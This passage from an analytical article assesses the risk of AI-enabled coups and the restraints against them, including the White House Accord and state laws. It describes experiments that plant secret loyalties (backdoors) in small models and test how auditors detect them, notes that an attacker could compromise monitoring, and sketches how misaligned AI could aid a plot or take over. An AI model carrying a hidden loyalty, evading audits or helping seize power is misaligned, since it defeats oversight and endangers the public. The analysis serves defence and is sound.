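Inspecting the training data worked better. Another AI model rated how worrying each training example seemed, in samples of 100. In one sample it gave seven examples the highest rating, and Lamerton and Roger had planted five of them. In a sample from data with far fewer planted examples, it gave three the highest rating. One of the three was planted, and finding even one would be enough to start an investigation.

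These were small models with a crude loyalty, and the behaviour often failed to appear when the auditing program ran the conversation. They may have passed the audit partly because the loyalty was so narrow, not because it was well hidden. Lamerton and Roger expect that a well-resourced attacker could make the behaviour more reliable, and that subtler training data might escape inspection. But they also cite earlier experiments in which researchers found a model's hidden aims by examining its internal workings, though never by asking it directly.

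Auditors have a reasonable chance of detecting a crude secret loyalty if they can see the training data and the inside of the model, but very little chance if they can only ask the model questions. The person they are investigating may decide which kind of access they get, and may also be able to tamper with other defences. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that an attacker who controls training could compromise the program that monitors the model.

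### Whether anyone would stop them

The South Korean case suggests that soldiers, legislators and judges would resist a coup. Forethought argues that plotters could succeed after automating only part of an army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power. Davidson told Filan that plotters might need only 10% of the robots if designers had built the other 90% to do nothing during a constitutional crisis. The inactive robots would leave the plotters unopposed, even though doing nothing seems safe when a robot is unsure how to act. Courts could rule against the plotters but would need somebody to enforce the ruling.

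This reply is persuasive only once armies have handed much of their fighting to autonomous machines. Until then, soldiers' loyalty to the law remains a strong defence in established democracies, as Davidson accepts. He is more worried about executive coups, and cites Venezuela's slide into authoritarian rule and the weakening of checks on power in Hungary. Neither depended on advanced AI, but a leader who already has obedient officials could use it to watch more people and enforce laws selectively against his opponents.

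Rivals also have AI, which is a good reason to doubt that anyone could stage such a coup soon. Several companies have models of similar strength, and open-weight models are only months behind, so a plotter's opponents could get advice and cyber defences nearly as good as his. Forethought expects fewer developers to compete at the front, either because costs rise or because a government merges the leading projects. It also argues that if AI speeds up its own development, a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in ability. The open-weight releases of 2026 give this forecast little support so far. But companies have begun to withhold their best hacking models, so the public no longer has access to everything insiders do.

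A conspiracy must also stay secret. If it needs 50 people and each has a 2% chance of giving it away, it has a little over a one-in-three chance of staying secret. With three people, the chance is 94%. Forethought argues that AI might allow plotters to manage with three. However, AI helpers can also expose a plot. Their work leaves records, like those investigators used to reconstruct what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. A model might refuse to help, or it might report the plot. It might also go along with the plot for reasons of its own. Forethought accepts that misaligned systems could help a dictator into power and then remove him.

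On this evidence, an AI-enabled military coup in an established democracy is unlikely in the next year or two, mainly because coups still need people. Each army or ministry that replaces staff with obedient machines weakens that protection, which would be hard to restore.

### Restraints, and who could remove them

Forethought wants developers to train models to refuse to help anyone, including the developer's own leaders, seize power or plant secret loyalties. Automation removes people who might refuse an order, and this training would partly make up for that, because a model could then refuse one, as the South Korean commander says he did. But many steps towards a coup, such as lobbying, are legal or look innocent, and in a constitutional crisis a model may not be able to tell whose orders are lawful. A chief executive could also have staff retrain the model, or could use one of the versions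 without safeguards that researchers keep for testing.

Logs would show who had asked a model for what. They restrain a leader only if he can't erase them, so someone he can't dismiss, such as an outside auditor, needs a copy. Forethought also suggests calculating a short code from a model's weights after training, called a digital fingerprint, and storing it in several places. If anyone altered the weights later, they would no longer match the fingerprint, but this check wouldn't reveal a loyalty that was already in the model when the fingerprint was taken.

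The two-person rule can apply to leaders as well as staff. Several officials might have to approve an order to a large group of military robots, and several teams might have to approve a change to a model's rules. A leader who appoints the approvers can get round this. Even an independent board may give in to pressure. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave unless he was reinstated, and within five days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone.

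Another proposal is to give legislators from every party, auditors and government bodies AI models comparable to the ones the leaders have, so that they could look for plots and plan a response. Whoever runs the computers could cut off their access, although a contract or a law would make that harder to do quietly.

Lamerton and Roger's results show why outside auditors need the training data, the code and the model itself. A company could undermine the audit by withholding some of these, or by hiring a less demanding auditor.

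Whistleblower protection restrains leaders only while human employees know what is going on, so a leader who replaces them with AI removes that restraint without repealing or breaking the law. Forethought therefore suggests setting up AI systems to alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup. This might work, but people would soon learn to ignore the alerts if false alarms were frequent.

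One objection is that a leader could remove most of these restraints on his way to power. Forethought replies that some, such as the terms of a contract between a company and a government, can be changed only if both sides agree. Measures that impose little burden are also harder to justify abolishing. And many leaders may be opportunists, like Reeves, who would never plan a coup but might seize power if they had the opportunity.

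The point about opportunists is persuasive, because a restraint can stop them by making the first step difficult. Forethought also argues that even the powerful have reason to support restraints now, because nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power. This is less convincing, since the heads of the largest AI companies and governments can guess that they are among the people most likely to have that chance.

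### What the Accord and the state laws cover

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promises internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors to oversee the rest. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

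The table compares the Accord and the main state laws with the restraints above.

| Restraint | White House Accord | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| Models that refuse to help seize power | Not mentioned | No known requirement |
| Logs that leaders can't erase | Promises monitoring, but not independent copies of the records | No known requirement |
| Approval by several parties | Directors oversee, but need not approve particular acts | No known requirement |
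| Shared access | Not mentioned | California receives reports on internal use, not access |
| Outside auditors | Promised | Illinois will require them from 2028 |
| Protected whistleblowers | Not mentioned | California protects certain employees |

The Accord mainly concerns models that misbehave or that help with hacking or with biological or chemical threats. Its most useful check on a chief executive is that auditors would report to independent directors, so he couldn't filter their findings. But the auditors would be checking whether the company's controls work as intended, which is little help if the person who set the controls has bad intentions. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors who are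 supposed to oversee him.

State laws are stronger because companies have to obey them, but they were written for other dangers. California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out seizures of power, and a safety plan can satisfy the Illinois auditors without addressing misuse by the chief executive. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that California has also passed laws to validate AI auditors, which should make it harder for companies to hire one who defers to them. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would cover internal risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation.

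The Accord does not limit what the government itself may do with AI, although Forethought lists heads of state and military officials among the most likely plotters. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring, its leaders are the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a senior defence official and the head of the federal personnel office. The president appoints all four, whereas Forethought wants the legislature and members of every major party to take part in oversight.

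Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that Trump signed an order in June asking companies to give the government a month's access to advanced models before release. The resulting framework was still confidential in September, when advocates used Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask him to publish it. Early access lets officials check on companies and repair weak systems, so it can reduce the danger from a rogue company executive. It also gives one branch of government a head start with powerful hacking tools, under terms that the public can't read. That head start is only a month, and the companies have the models even earlier, so the government's access is far from exclusive. Publishing the terms and giving Congress the same access would remove most of the worry.

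### Few hands or many

Giving only a few people access to a model's weights, rather than releasing them widely, protects the public from terrorists and thieves but makes it easier for those few people to seize power. A single, heavily guarded national project would probably protect best against foreign spies, and it is also the setting of Forethought's story about Nathan Reeves.

Forethought would decide case by case who gets access to each AI capability. It wants companies to share AI that is good at planning and strategy widely, because it is useful to honest people and most dangerous when only one side has it. Hacking tools should go first to those who defend critical systems. Few people should have AI that designs weapons, and several government bodies should oversee those who do. Models that can help make a pandemic virus should be treated like AI that designs weapons, since a single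 malicious user among millions could be enough to start a pandemic.

Several institutions can share a model without each holding a copy of its weights. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year (another invented figure). If five institutions each keep a copy, the chance of at least one theft is about 5%. If one secure site holds the only copy and the other four institutions use it through monitored connections, the risk stays closer to 1%, and no institution has the model to itself.

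Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview works somewhat like this. By June, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had extended access to another 150 organisations while keeping the weights. But Anthropic chose the organisations and can remove them. An arrangement meant to restrain the company's leaders would need some members whom those leaders could not remove. Whoever ran the secure site could still shut out the other members by force or by unplugging a cable, but those members would notice at once.
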